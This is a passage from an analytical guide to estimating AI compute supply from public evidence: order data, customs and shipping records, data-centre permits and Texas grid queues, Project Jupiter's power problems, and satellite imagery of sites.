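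Outsiders can't directly observe whether two suppliers of computing power are ordering chips for the same customer. S&P Global reported Huang's statement in October 2025 that cumulative demand for Blackwell and Rubin through 2026 came to $500 billion, but a single total doesn't separate out duplicate orders. One check is to compare a buyer's orders with the powered space it will have. Payment terms also matter, because a buyer who pays up front has less reason to over-order. Nvidia's customers took an average of 60 days to pay in the July 2026 quarter, up from 45, after Nvidia gave some creditworthy buyers longer terms on large agreements. Longer terms make over-ordering cheaper, but they don't show that these buyers ordered too much.

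Orders can also fail for other reasons. In November 2025 Kress said that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" because of geopolitics and competition in China, according to a call summary reposted by Climateer Investing (2025). In the same quarter Nvidia's inventory rose by 32% and its supply commitments by 63%. Revenue still reached a record the following year because other customers were waiting. In a shortage, a cancelled order mostly changes who receives the chips, but it would reduce output once supply catches up with demand.

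Capacity plans carry the opposite risk, that the chips arrive late. TSMC's packaging is expected to grow from 70,000 to 100,000 wafers a month during 2026. If the expansion started three months late and then proceeded at the planned pace, TSMC would package about 940,000 wafers over the year instead of 1.02 million, a shortfall of 8%. It would end the year at 92,500 a month, still within the analysts' range of 90,000 to 110,000, so the year-end estimate would appear correct despite the shortfall of about 80,000 wafers.

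## Reading customs and shipping records

Company accounts show how much a supplier has sold but seldom where the goods went. Customs records show some of this, because AI hardware crosses several borders on its way to a data centre and must be declared at each one. The national totals come out every month and cover every company that ships through the country. But they are easy to misread, because AI servers share customs codes with laptops, the same chip can appear in the records of three or four countries, and a jump in value may only reflect higher prices.

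### What a customs record holds

For each shipment, the exporter or importer declares a product code, a value, a quantity or weight, the other country involved and the means of transport. Statistics offices total these declarations by code, country and month, and usually leave out company names. The codes come from the Harmonized System (HS), which nearly all trading countries use. The first four digits form the heading, the next two narrow it down, and each country can add more digits of its own.

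Three customs headings cover most AI hardware: 8542 for integrated circuits, including memory; 8473 for computer parts, including graphics cards; and 8471 for computers, including servers. According to TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), Nvidia puts its DGX and HGX servers under 8471.50, while its accelerators and graphics cards typically fall under 8473.30. But Taiwan's International Trade Administration publishes figures only for whole headings, so its total for 8471 combines cheap laptops and tablets with Nvidia's most expensive servers.

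If a country exports $1 billion of laptops and $1 billion of AI servers a month, a 50% rise in server exports and a 20% fall in laptop exports would raise the total for heading 8471, which covers both, by only 15%. Six-digit figures, where a country publishes them, remove most of this problem because laptops have their own code, 8471.30. Some agencies also count servers separately. *受惠人工智慧應用需求持續強勁，伺服器產值將續創佳績* (2025), from Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs, put Taiwan's server exports at $15.69 billion for January to September 2024, up 159% from a year earlier, with 78.9% going to the United States. That total still includes ordinary servers without AI chips.

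Where no finer customs code exists, value per kilogram can help show the mix of products under a heading. A GB300 rack that costs $3.5 million and weighs about 1.4 tonnes is worth $2,500 per kilogram. If packed laptops are assumed to be worth $300 per kilogram, a heading that held only laptops and these racks and averaged $900 per kilogram would be 27% racks by weight and 76% by value. Real headings include many other products, so this gives only a rough idea of the mix.

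Memory is harder to isolate because Korea has no customs code for HBM. Segye Ilbo's *수출 하방 받치는 HBM 등 복합구조칩·SSD…11개월째 세자릿수↑* reports that most HBM falls under "multi-chip packages", a category that also includes other stacked chips. Exports in that category were $13.97 billion in November 2026, almost triple the level a year earlier.

The trade ministry's broader product groups can be misleading too. Korea's "computer" exports rose 410% that month to $7.13 billion, and solid-state drives made up $6.86 billion (96%) of that. Data centres need storage, but these drives contain no AI chips, so the rise does not indicate a surge in AI servers.

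### From Korean memory to American servers

| Leg | What travels | Heading | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea to Taiwan | Memory, including HBM | 8542 | No separate code for HBM |
| Taiwan to Mexico and other assembly countries | Graphics cards and AI modules | 8473 | Other computer parts share the heading |
| Taiwan, Mexico or Vietnam to the United States | Complete servers | 8471 | Laptops and ordinary servers share the heading |

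Much of Korea's HBM goes to Taiwan for packaging. Korea's total chip exports also include memory for phones and PCs around the world, so Taiwan's memory imports from Korea are a better guide to AI chip production. SemiAnalysis' *Chipbook Sample* (2025) uses these imports as an indicator of HBM consumption at TSMC. In the latest month it covers, they were up 92% from a year earlier, while Korea's memory exports to all countries were up 41%. The gap is consistent with strong demand for HBM, although the import figure also includes ordinary memory bought by Taiwan's server makers.

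The earliest data come from Korea, which publishes exports for the first 20 days of each month about ten days before the full figure. Exports of all goods to Taiwan rose 149.7% in the first 20 days of November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Exports more than double in 1st 20 days of November* (2026). Exports to China rose 145.6%, so the Taiwan figure is weak evidence that HBM exports in particular rose.

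The 20-day figures are also a poor basis for estimating the full month. The Straits Times' *South Korea's export boom stays strong ahead of central bank rate decision* (2026) reported that Korea exported $27.5 billion of chips in the first 20 days of October 2026. That was 49% of the full-month total of $56.4 billion. Applying that share to the $38.5 billion in the November release would have given a forecast of $79 billion, but the actual figure was $63 billion. One reason is that Korea has public holidays in early October and none in early November.

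Holidays also distort year-over-year growth. Total exports in those first 20 days of October were 105.4% higher than a year earlier, but only 65.9% higher after adjusting for working days, because the Chuseok holiday had moved from October to September.

Taiwan exports AI hardware both as parts and as complete servers. Its finance ministry classifies servers and graphics cards as information, communication and audio-video products. Exports in that category reached $47.6 billion in October 2026, up 72.9% from a year earlier, according to NOWnews' *創歷史新高！台灣10月出口首破900億美元 AI需求帶旺電子業* (2026). Exports of electronic components, which include chips, came to another $32.7 billion.

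Some of these goods go straight to American buyers, but many go to another country first for assembly. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) estimates from a proxy that the value of US server imports almost doubled in the first nine months of 2025 compared with the same months of 2024. The servers came largely from Mexico and Vietnam, so anyone who tracked only shipments from Taiwan to the United States would have missed much of this growth.

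Adding up the exports from each leg of the supply chain counts the same hardware several times. Suppose Korea ships $3,000 of memory to Taiwan, Taiwan ships the finished module to Mexico for $30,000, and Mexico ships that module's share of a server to the United States for $40,000. The three countries record $73,000 of exports, but the buyer gets $40,000 of equipment. Taiwan's own trade figures have the same problem. Its imports of information, communication and audio-video products rose 126.4% in October 2026, according to RTTNews' *Taiwan Trade Surplus Grows In October* (2026), and some of those products may have left again inside servers. A forecaster can avoid double counting by measuring trade at one border and using the other legs as checks.

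Moving assembly to another country can also change trade figures without changing supply. If a Taiwanese company moves final assembly to Mexico, Taiwan exports modules instead of more expensive servers, and the value of its exports falls. If the company moves assembly to the United States, American server imports fall too, although American data centres receive just as many servers.

Customs records for chipmaking equipment can give much longer warning. SemiAnalysis estimates that manufacturing follows imports of this equipment by 6 to 18 months. In the latest month of its 2025 sample, Taiwan's imports of the equipment were 96% higher than a year earlier. This was good evidence of new factory capacity, though not necessarily for AI chips.

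### Checking one country's record against another's

Every cross-border shipment should appear twice, as an export in one country and an import in the other. The two values normally differ, because exporters usually leave out international freight and insurance while many importing countries include them. Goods can also leave in one month and arrive in the next. The comparison is therefore

expected imports = recorded exports + freight and insurance + goods in transit at the start of the month − goods in transit at the end

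Suppose Taiwan records $1 billion of exports to Mexico in a month, and freight and insurance add $10 million. If $100 million of goods were on the way when the month began and $200 million when it ended, Mexico should record $910 million of imports. If it records $700 million, $210 million is unexplained.

A gap between two countries' records of the same trade usually has a harmless explanation. The countries may have put the same product under different codes. They may also have recorded different trading partners, because importers generally record the country of origin while exporters record the last destination they know of. If a Taiwanese company flies modules to Texas and a truck takes them on to Mexico, Taiwan may record an export to the United States while Mexico records an import from Taiwan. Adding up several months removes most of the timing differences, and comparing both countries'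 totals for a wider group of codes can reveal a classification problem. A gap that remains after both checks is more likely to mean that goods went somewhere else.

Mexico's server exports to the United States provide another check. If Taiwan's module shipments to Mexico double, those exports should rise within a few months. If they don't, the modules may be in storage, or Mexican assembly plants may be short of another part.

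Bills of lading, the receipts carriers issue for cargo, give more detail about individual shipments. They usually name the sender and receiver and describe the goods. US customs releases data from ships' manifests, and commercial services compile it into searchable databases. Customs does not release the same data for aircraft or trucks, so the databases miss servers flown in from Taiwan or trucked in from Mexico, which together probably account for much of the trade.

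Flying a rack can cost less than waiting for a ship. At $6 per kilogram, sending a 1.4-tonne rack by air costs $8,400. If the rack costs $3.5 million and the buyer's cost of capital is 10% a year, waiting 30 days for a ship costs nearly $29,000.

Bill-of-lading databases cover only ships, so a change in the mode of transport can look like a change in supply. If a buyer receives 20 racks by sea and 80 by air one month, then 10 by sea and 110 by air the next, the bills would show deliveries halving when the total had risen by 20%. US importers can also ask customs to keep their names confidential, and some bills name a freight company instead of the final buyer. Official trade statistics cover air and land as well as sea, so they are better for estimating totals. Bills of lading are more useful for heavy equipment that nearly always travels by ship.

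### Separating price from volume

Value, price and volume are related by

1 + growth in value = (1 + growth in price) × (1 + growth in volume)

Korea's exports of petroleum products, for example, rose 80% in value in the year to October 2026 while their volume fell 7.5%, according to 김, in *10월 수출 1153억달러 '역대 2위'…반도체 564억달러 견인*. Prices must therefore have risen by about 95%.

The same calculation matters more for Korean semiconductors, whose exports rose 264.9% in the year to November 2026, to $62.98 billion. Segye Ilbo's *'반도체의 힘'… 11월 수출액 1216억弗 역대 최대* (2026) reported that the trade ministry credited high prices and a larger supply of HBM from expanded factories. But Soha's *Không phải Mỹ hay Trung Quốc* (2026) points out that the ministry's release does not give the contribution of each. The implied growth in volume depends on the assumed rise in prices.

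| Assumed rise in prices | Implied rise in volume |
|---|---|
| None | 265% |
| 50% | 143% |
| 100% | 82% |
| 160% | 40% |
| 182% | 29% |
| 265% | None |

The Bank of Korea's price index can narrow this range. Semiconductor export prices on that index rose 182.0% in the year to September and 159.8% in the year to October, according to HeadTopics' *한국은행, 10월 수입물가 1.8% 하락·수출물가 반등 발표*. The value of chip exports rose 259.4% in October, which implies that volume rose about 38%. If prices rose at the same annual rate in November, volume was up about 40%. That is still rapid growth, but an analyst who treated the whole increase in value as extra chips would have overestimated volume growth more than sixfold. The index comes out about two weeks after the month ends, so anyone who needs an estimate on the day of the export release has to assume a price.

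The Bank of Korea calculates its export volume index by dividing an export value index by an export price index, as Hankyung's *10월 수출량 소폭 늘며 두달째 증가세…수출금액은 -3.5%* explains. If the price index follows the same products over time, a shift from ordinary memory to HBM counts as higher volume. If export value is instead divided by the number of chips, the same shift counts as a higher price.

In July 2026, the value of Korea's HBM-related exports fell 20.5% from June and the number of units fell 27.4%, while the average price rose 9.5% to $76.13, according to 송 (2026), in *HBM 수출단가 두달새 31%↑… 8월 반도체 수출 '역대 최대'*. Most of these units were probably cheaper products, since the HBM stacks that Samsung shipped to China at the end of 2024 were worth roughly $190 to $240 each, based on the earlier estimates from SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI.

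Suppose an HBM stack costs $300 and every other item in the category costs $20. If HBM's share of units rose from 17.7% to 20.0%, the average price would rise from June's level to July's without either price changing. The number of HBM stacks would then have fallen by 18% instead of 27%.

Either July figure would look like a serious drop in supply, but the drop was probably short-lived. If the July figures cover the same multi-chip packages as the November data, exports rose 39% between July and November. An analyst who had issued a warning based only on the July figures would have had to withdraw it.

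Oxford Economics' *Asia Chip Export Index May 2026* (2026) provides a wider measure by adding up exports of integrated circuits from Taiwan, South Korea, mainland China, Japan and Singapore. In March 2026 they were up 80.7% in value and 28.3% in volume from a year earlier, which implies a 41% rise in average value per unit. Oxford Economics attributes the record gap between value and volume growth to the pricing power of advanced chips. A shift towards more expensive chips would also widen the gap, and these growth figures alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

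Neither figure measures compute. A cheap controller and an AI processor may each count as one chip, so total volume can grow slowly while computing power grows fast. Carpinelli and colleagues raise a similar problem with US statistics, where agencies may struggle to account for rapid changes in the price and performance of GPU servers. Export volume is therefore most useful for detecting a change in direction. Converting it to H100e requires separate evidence about which chips were shipped.

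### Low bases and early buying

Taiwan's exports reached a record $87.2 billion in September 2026, up 60.9% from a year earlier. Pantheon Macroeconomics, a forecasting company, had predicted growth of 34.0%. Its economist Meekita Gupta attributed the strong growth to a resurgence in AI servers and said forecasters had missed how sharply server-related shipments fell in September 2025 (The Standard, 2026). That fall made the latest annual growth look faster because it lowered the base for comparison.

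The low base explains only part of the forecast error. Total exports in September 2025 were $54.25 billion, then the third-highest month on record (Taipei Times, 2025). In October 2025 they reached a record $61.8 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Taiwan's October exports hit record $61.8 bn, surge 49.7% on AI boom* (2025). If September 2025 had been as strong as that October, growth a year later would still have been 41%. Even on that generous assumption, the low base accounts for about 20 percentage points of the 27-point error.

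Comparing exports with those of two years earlier reduces the effect of a single odd month. Taiwan's annual export growth slipped from 60.9% in September 2026 to 58.9% in October because October 2025 had been so strong, a drop that could be mistaken for an early sign of a slowdown. Growth over two years rose from about 115% to about 138%. Both comparisons measure the value of exports, which Taiwan's finance ministry attributed partly to higher prices, so they overstate the growth in hardware.

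Buyers can also distort trade figures by ordering early. In January 2025, with new US tariffs on Mexico expected, Taiwan's exports to Mexico rose to $2.7 billion, 4.8 times the figure a year earlier. Most were graphics cards, according to TrendForce's *Taiwan's Exports to Mexico Soar 480% in January* (2025). The 480% increase in the headline would mean 5.8 times, but the increase was more than $2 billion on either reading. Taiwan's total exports rose by only about $1.6 billion, so exports to the rest of the world fell. The rise in exports to Mexico is more striking because Lunar New Year fell in January in 2025 and in February in 2024, which left fewer working days in January 2025.

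Taiwan's finance ministry said that companies had been stocking up in case of a trade war. If an assembly plant that needs 100 modules a month brings February's order forward, it imports 200 in January and none in February, but builds the same number of servers. A forecaster who expected January's rate to continue would predict twice as many servers as the plant intended to make. Averaging January and February avoids the error but delays the forecast by a month.

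Early buying probably exaggerated a real increase in US computer imports in 2025. Carpinelli and colleagues report that imports of computers and peripherals grew 236%, 47% and 24% in the first three quarters. These figures seem plausible only as annualised rates, which would mean rises of about 35%, 10% and 6% from one quarter to the next. The early surge fits with stockpiling, but imports kept rising later in the year, when they should have fallen if buyers had only brought orders forward.

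Buyers can also order early because they expect prices to rise. Taiwan's exports in March 2026 were 61.8% higher than a year earlier, and the finance ministry said manufacturers were buying early as components became more expensive (Hsu, 2026, *Exports hit record US$80.18bn on AI*). This stockpiling is harder to spot than buying before a tariff because there is no fixed date after which orders should drop.

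### The Malaysian shipments

Malaysia appeared to import $2.74 billion of GPUs in April 2025, a record. The total for January to April was $6.45 billion, already more than the $4.88 billion for all of 2024. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China, so the surge raised suspicions that companies were sending Nvidia chips there through Malaysia. Bloomberg reported that Singapore was also investigating servers that had allegedly gone to Malaysia with banned Nvidia chips inside.

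TrendForce traces the April figure to a post on X that cited Taiwanese government data. The post therefore presented Taiwan's record of exports to Malaysia as Malaysian imports, and no one had compared that record with Malaysia's own. The "GPU" label is also doubtful. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia were $2.4 billion in March, up from $161 million a year earlier, while exports of computer parts were only $61 million, so most of the trade was almost certainly in complete machines under heading 8471. Taiwan's published figures for that heading don't separate AI servers from other products, but AI servers are the likely explanation for the fifteenfold increase, since laptop demand rarely grows that fast.

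None of this shows where the servers went next. Nvidia's accounts don't show it either, because the company reports revenue by the customer's billing location, which may not be where the chips are. Malaysia's exports of the same goods would be better evidence. If those exports rose soon after the imports and by a similar amount, the servers were quite possibly re-exported. If exports stayed flat, the servers were probably still in Malaysia, unless someone had moved them under a false declaration.

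Electricity capacity can also be used to check whether the servers are running in Malaysia. If each AI chip costs $50,000 including its share of the server, $6.45 billion buys about 129,000 chips. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts each, they need roughly 190 to 260 megawatts of IT power. If Malaysian data centres had added far less than that by the time the servers should have been running, the servers were either in storage or in another country.

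## Reading permits, grid requests and equipment orders

Developers have to apply for permission to build a data center and for electricity to run it, often years before the chips arrive. In the United States, many of these applications are public, and they are some of the earliest evidence of new computing capacity. But applying is cheap and many projects never go ahead, so adding up the applications far overstates how much capacity will be built.

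### What developers file before they build

A data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, according to the SemiAnalysis article *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). The land deal tends to come first, although the deed may name a shell company. Zoning decisions, tax agreements, permit applications and power requests follow in an order that varies by site. The records below are for Project Jupiter, a campus in southern New Mexico that Oracle is developing for OpenAI. Their dates come from the SemiAnalysis article and The New Mexican's *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney’s legal threats* (2026).

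| Record | What it can reveal | Date for Project Jupiter |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum with the state | Developer and official support | February 2025 |
| County bond or tax agreement | Location, owner, ceiling on investment | September 2025 |
| Air permit applications | Number and size of generators, often site plans | November 2025 |
| Gas pipeline application | Daily gas volume, planned start date | January 2026 |

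In June 2026 Oracle said it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027, so these records date from about one to two years before the planned opening.

Public records can still be easy to miss. Many officials signed nondisclosure agreements about Project Jupiter, and several state officials and advocates first heard of the nearly 900-page pipeline application from a reporter, according to Source NM's *Texas energy company seeks federal approval for pipeline through New Mexico* (2026).

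Records for the same site can also imply different sizes. County commissioners approved $165 billion of bonds for Project Jupiter. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre, including its chips, typically costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which would make the campus 5.5 gigawatts. The pipeline would deliver 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day, equivalent to 4.9 gigawatts of continuous heat. If the generators turn 35–55% of that into electricity, the site gets 1.7 to 2.7 gigawatts, at most half of what the bonds imply. The bond total is a ceiling and may allow for many years of replacement equipment, so the gas volume is probably the better guide.

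Zoning disputes are a weak signal of lost capacity. Large companies hold land in several places, and Knuhtsen and colleagues say that developers increasingly withdraw a proposal before a formal vote and refile it in a county more likely to approve it. A forecaster who subtracts every withdrawn project from the national total will therefore subtract some capacity that has only moved elsewhere.

### Estimating power from generator permits

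Most data centres have diesel generators for backup power. The generators pollute the air, so the owner normally needs an air quality permit, and the application lists how many there are and how much power each can produce. Multiplying the two gives the backup capacity, which designers often match to the site's peak load.

Suppose a large cloud company's permit lists 100 generators of 3 megawatts each. If the generators can power the whole site, its peak load is 300 megawatts. Dividing by Epoch AI's factor of 1.2 for cooling and other overheads gives 250 megawatts of IT power, enough for about 125,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each.

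This estimate can be much too low. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes far below peak load, increasingly so at the largest AI data centres. One likely reason is that a training run can restart from a saved copy after a power cut, so the owner may back up only storage, networking and some of the cooling. If the 100 generators cover only 40% of peak load, that load is 750 megawatts instead of 300. The estimate can also be too high if some generators are spares.

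Other figures in the permits help check the result. A permit document for Google's data centre in Omaha lists a cooling-water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts of cooling. Epoch AI estimated 210.5 megawatts for the same building from the size and number of its cooling towers. For the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

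Even an accurate permit only describes a plan, and the owner may build less or build later. Satellite images are better for checking what has already been built. Permits are harder to find in some places than others because each local government decides what to put online, and rules outside the United States vary widely.

### The Texas grid queue

The clearest case of early records overstating supply is in Texas. In April 2026 ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of the state, was assessing more than 410 gigawatts of requests from large electricity users, over 87% of it for data centres. The grid's record demand was about 85 gigawatts. Assuming 2 kilowatts per chip and a facility overhead factor of 1.4, the data centre requests would be enough to power nearly 130 million AI chips, over six times the number that the largest chip designers had shipped by late 2025.

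Many of the requests are "phantom" loads from large cloud companies considering several sites, according to Energy Central's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. A company that wants one 500-megawatt data centre and applies in five places adds 2,500 megawatts to the queue. Knuhtsen and colleagues classed 311 gigawatts of the April total as phantom demand, leaving about 100 gigawatts.

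The problem can carry over into official forecasts. ERCOT's preliminary forecast that month put peak demand at 368 gigawatts in 2032, including more than 250 gigawatts from large projects, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. ERCOT's chief executive said this was more growth than he expected.

Texas Senate Bill 6, signed in 2025, makes it harder to hold a place in the queue without a real project. Applicants must prove they control a site, pay at least $100,000 for a grid study, and accept that the grid operator can cut them off in an emergency. They must also cover most of the cost of the grid upgrades they need and disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas, according to Kern (2026), *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*.

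ERCOT added a financial test for Batch Zero, its first combined study of projects of 75 megawatts or more. Most applicants had to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). For a one-gigawatt site, that is $50 million, less than 0.2% of the roughly $30 billion it would cost to build and equip. Under draft state rules, a project that withdrew would lose at least 80% of the security, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The requirement would hardly deter a company with a real gigawatt project, but a speculator with five one-gigawatt applications would risk losing at least $200 million.

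The queue has kept growing anyway, from 226 gigawatts in late 2025 to 410 in April 2026, 438 in June and 474 in August. Growth slowed from more than 35 gigawatts a month before April to about 16 a month afterwards. That fits SemiAnalysis's view that the new law had begun to discourage speculative filings, though four totals are weak evidence that the law caused the slowdown.

ERCOT's sorting of the applications is more useful than the total. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives the provisional results from September:

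| Batch Zero class | Projects | Gigawatts | Share of gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base load (already running, or with studies and equipment purchases well advanced) | 204 | 66.4 | 13% |
| Studied load (still needs a study and a share of grid capacity) | 158 | 127.9 | 26% |
| Excluded | 373 | 302.2 | 61% |

Some of the base load is already running, so even the 66.4 gigawatts is not all new. If about a quarter of the studied load is real, the total is close to the 100 gigawatts that remain after SemiAnalysis's discount.

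### The August 2026 pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the grid connection process. The same day ERCOT paused Batch Zero and stopped approving new connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. In September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres until the audit was complete. The agency resumed issuing them on 16 November, but as of 28 November National Law Review had found no public sign that the grid pause had ended.

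ERCOT plans to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to regulators on 17 December. By 3 December, 95% of the projects had answered its questions, but only six of more than 400 were willing to have their individual answers published, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Outsiders will therefore get better totals but little new information about particular sites. The pause could outlast the audit, because Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium of her own when she takes office in January.

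The pause will probably affect compute in 2027 less than the headlines suggest. It does not cover data centres under construction that ERCOT had already approved, sites that generate all their own power, or parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). Later years are more at risk. Vegas (2026) told state legislators in *ERCOT Update* that each project is supposed to learn from Batch Zero how much grid power it can have in each year from 2028 to 2032. The pause has delayed those allocations, which would be among the best long-range signals available.

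It has also disrupted the records. ERCOT is postponing its long-term load forecast, and the eight-week halt in environmental permits left a gap in the permit data. An analyst who counted permits in October could have mistaken that gap for a fall in demand.

Most moratoriums deserve less attention than the one in Texas. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues noted that four Indiana counties with no data centres had enacted moratoriums, and that Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 megawatts planned. It is worth checking how much capacity was likely to open in an area before adjusting a forecast for a moratorium there.

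### Testing whether a project is serious

SemiAnalysis treats a project as past the riskiest stage once it has at least two, and preferably three, of the following:

- secured land, through a purchase, a long lease or an exclusive agreement
- a defined source of power, either a grid connection or on-site generation
- approved permits, including air permits for any on-site generation

A press release meets none of these conditions. In June 2025 APR Energy announced a possible 400-megawatt campus in Texas, with the first phase due in early 2026. The company was still looking for a developer and customers, and a year later SemiAnalysis had seen no news of the project.

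Developers open campuses in phases, so each phase needs to be checked separately. Cloudburst announced a 1.2-gigawatt site in San Marcos, Texas, but planned only 50 megawatts for 2026. Some public estimates included all 1.2 gigawatts in 2026, 24 times the company's plan. Errors like this contribute to the dispute over how much 2026 capacity is late.

ERCOT's audit uses similar criteria. Developers must show a lease, purchase agreement or site designs, along with purchase orders or delivery schedules for equipment that takes months or years to arrive, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. ERCOT staff also visit sites that are due to connect soon.

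A project that meets two of the three conditions is more likely to go ahead, but the missing one can still determine when it opens. A site with land and building permits can finish its data halls on time and then wait years for power.

### What equipment orders add

A data centre needs transformers to lower the voltage of its electricity supply, and switchgear to distribute the power and cut it off during a fault. Sites that generate their own electricity also need turbines, engines or fuel cells. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that most critical items take more than a year to arrive and that several large manufacturers have no free capacity on their main lines for three to four years. One transformer part, the tap-changer bushing, takes three to five years.

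These delays put a limit on how soon a site can open:

earliest opening = order date + delivery time + installation and testing

If a developer orders a transformer in December 2026 with a two-year delivery time, and installation and testing take three months, the site can't use that transformer to open before March 2029. This limit applies only to that plan, since the developer may find a faster option, such as a Chinese supplier or a prefabricated power system.

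Deposits are stronger evidence than applications because they put more money at risk. SemiAnalysis has heard that buyers of on-site power systems now commonly prepay 10–15% to hold a place in the queue. If a gigawatt of on-site generation costs $2 billion, the prepayment is $200–300 million, four to six times ERCOT's security for a site of the same size.

Outsiders rarely see the orders. Suppliers publish order backlogs, but these usually combine many customers, and a cancellation may not show up because the next buyer takes the slot. Utilities' spending plans offer another check. Utility Dive reported that Oncor, a Texas network company, has a $47.5 billion capital plan with no spending tied to Batch Zero, and that it told analysts none would be added before 2027.

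### Project Jupiter's missing power

Project Jupiter had land, money and a customer, but no secure source of power. In November 2025 its developers applied for air permits for two gas power plants on the campus. A plant that can emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year counts as a major source and faces stricter review. The developers asked for limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons. In December the state replied that the plants were capable of emitting up to 521 and 388 tons, and that limits so close to the threshold would be hard to enforce.

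The turbines weren't certain either. One application listed 34, from two manufacturers, "depending on availability for purchase". In March 2026 the state postponed its decision from April to July and ordered a public hearing. Oracle withdrew both applications on 27 April and instead proposed fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons a year.

Fuel cells still need gas, and the pipeline meant to supply it had also run into problems. It was due to open on 15 August 2026 under the contract. On 20 March the State Land Office refused to let it cross state land, and on 13 April staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) objected that the application lacked a historic-preservation clearance. The company did not fix this within the 30 days allowed, so FERC began a longer review on 15 May. SemiAnalysis moved its estimate of first power to 2029. On 10 June, Oracle's guidance was still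 the first half of 2027.

The pipeline company has since moved its target to February 2027, while Oracle maintained that the project "remains on schedule" (Source NM, *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027*, 2026). By October Oracle was considering trucking in gas (Gentin, *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*, 2026). A tanker of liquefied gas holds roughly 800 dekatherms, so replacing the whole pipeline would take about 500 deliveries a day. Trucks could more plausibly supply a first phase, since 100 megawatts of fuel cells at 50% efficiency would need about 20 a day.

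The air permit is now also late. Oracle revised the fuel-cell design in October, and in early November the state and the developers asked to cancel the 7 December hearing, according to KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026). The state could not say how long its review would take. The finished buildings had no power, and the incoming governor, Deb Haaland, planned to pause large data-centre development on her first day in office.

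Oracle's date now looks unlikely, because the developers can't build the power plant without the air permit. SemiAnalysis's 2029 date is less certain, because trucked gas or a quick federal decision could bring some power sooner, while a state pause could delay it further. The problem was visible early in the public files. The state objected at least a year before Oracle's delivery window opened, and FERC began its longer review more than seven months before the window.

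## Reading satellite and thermal images of data centres

Satellite images show how much of a planned data centre has been built by a given date. Large data centres suit this kind of monitoring because they cover a lot of land and keep most of their cooling equipment outdoors. An analyst can date each stage of construction and use the cooling units to estimate the site's power. The chips are indoors, so the analyst has to infer their type and number from other evidence.

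### Finding and recognising a site

Epoch AI usually begins with a news report, permit or company announcement that gives a data centre's town or county. Its researchers then search the area on Google Earth and in free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of newly cleared land there. They identified the buildings by comparing them with a known Amazon site in Indiana. Companies reuse their designs, so each confirmed site makes the owner's next one easier to spot. A search for a Meta building in New Albany, Ohio, also turned up Amazon and Microsoft sites.

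A data hall seen from above is a large building with a flat, pale roof, and so is a warehouse. The equipment around the building helps tell them apart:

- Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, beside the building or on its roof.
- Backup generators are plain, narrow boxes without fans, in evenly spaced rows along the walls.
- A substation in the United States is usually an open grey slab with transformers, cables and thin metal frames on it.

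A large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. This is a guideline, since designs differ between companies and countries. In China and the United Arab Emirates, for example, a data centre's substation may be inside a building. A substation next to a data hall may also serve a neighbouring site.

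The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find unknown data centres from images alone. Its study focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller ones often occupy ordinary commercial buildings. Epoch AI's discoveries in New Albany are only a partial exception, because its researchers were already searching a business park where they expected to find a data centre.

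### What free and paid images show

| Image | Cost | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, 10 metres per pixel | Free | Cleared land, roads, building outlines, roofs |
| Google Earth archive, often much sharper | Free | Foundations, steel frames, some equipment, but on dates the user can't choose |
| Commercial, 50 centimetres per pixel | Hundreds to several thousand dollars per image | Substations, generator rows, cooling towers, gas turbines |
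| Commercial, 30 centimetres or finer | Hundreds to several thousand dollars per image | Small fans on individual chillers |

High resolution matters because the fans are small. A cooling tower's fan may be 5.5 metres across, which is about half a pixel in a Sentinel-2 image, 11 pixels at 50 centimetres and 18 at 30 centimetres. A chiller's fan is about one metre across, or two pixels at 50 centimetres, which is too few to count fans with any confidence.

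Free satellite images arrive every few days in clear weather, but high-resolution images are much rarer. By August 2026, Epoch AI had two high-resolution images, taken about three months apart, of a data centre that the cloud company Nebius uses in New Jersey. If a row of chillers appears only in the second of two such images, the best estimate of when it arrived is the midpoint between the two dates, which could be off by up to about six weeks.

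At $1,000 an image, monthly images of 50 campuses would cost $600,000 a year, while two images of each would cost $100,000. It makes sense to follow a site with free images until the roof is on, then buy a sharp one to count the cooling units. Cloud can still block the view, especially in rainy regions.

### Dating construction

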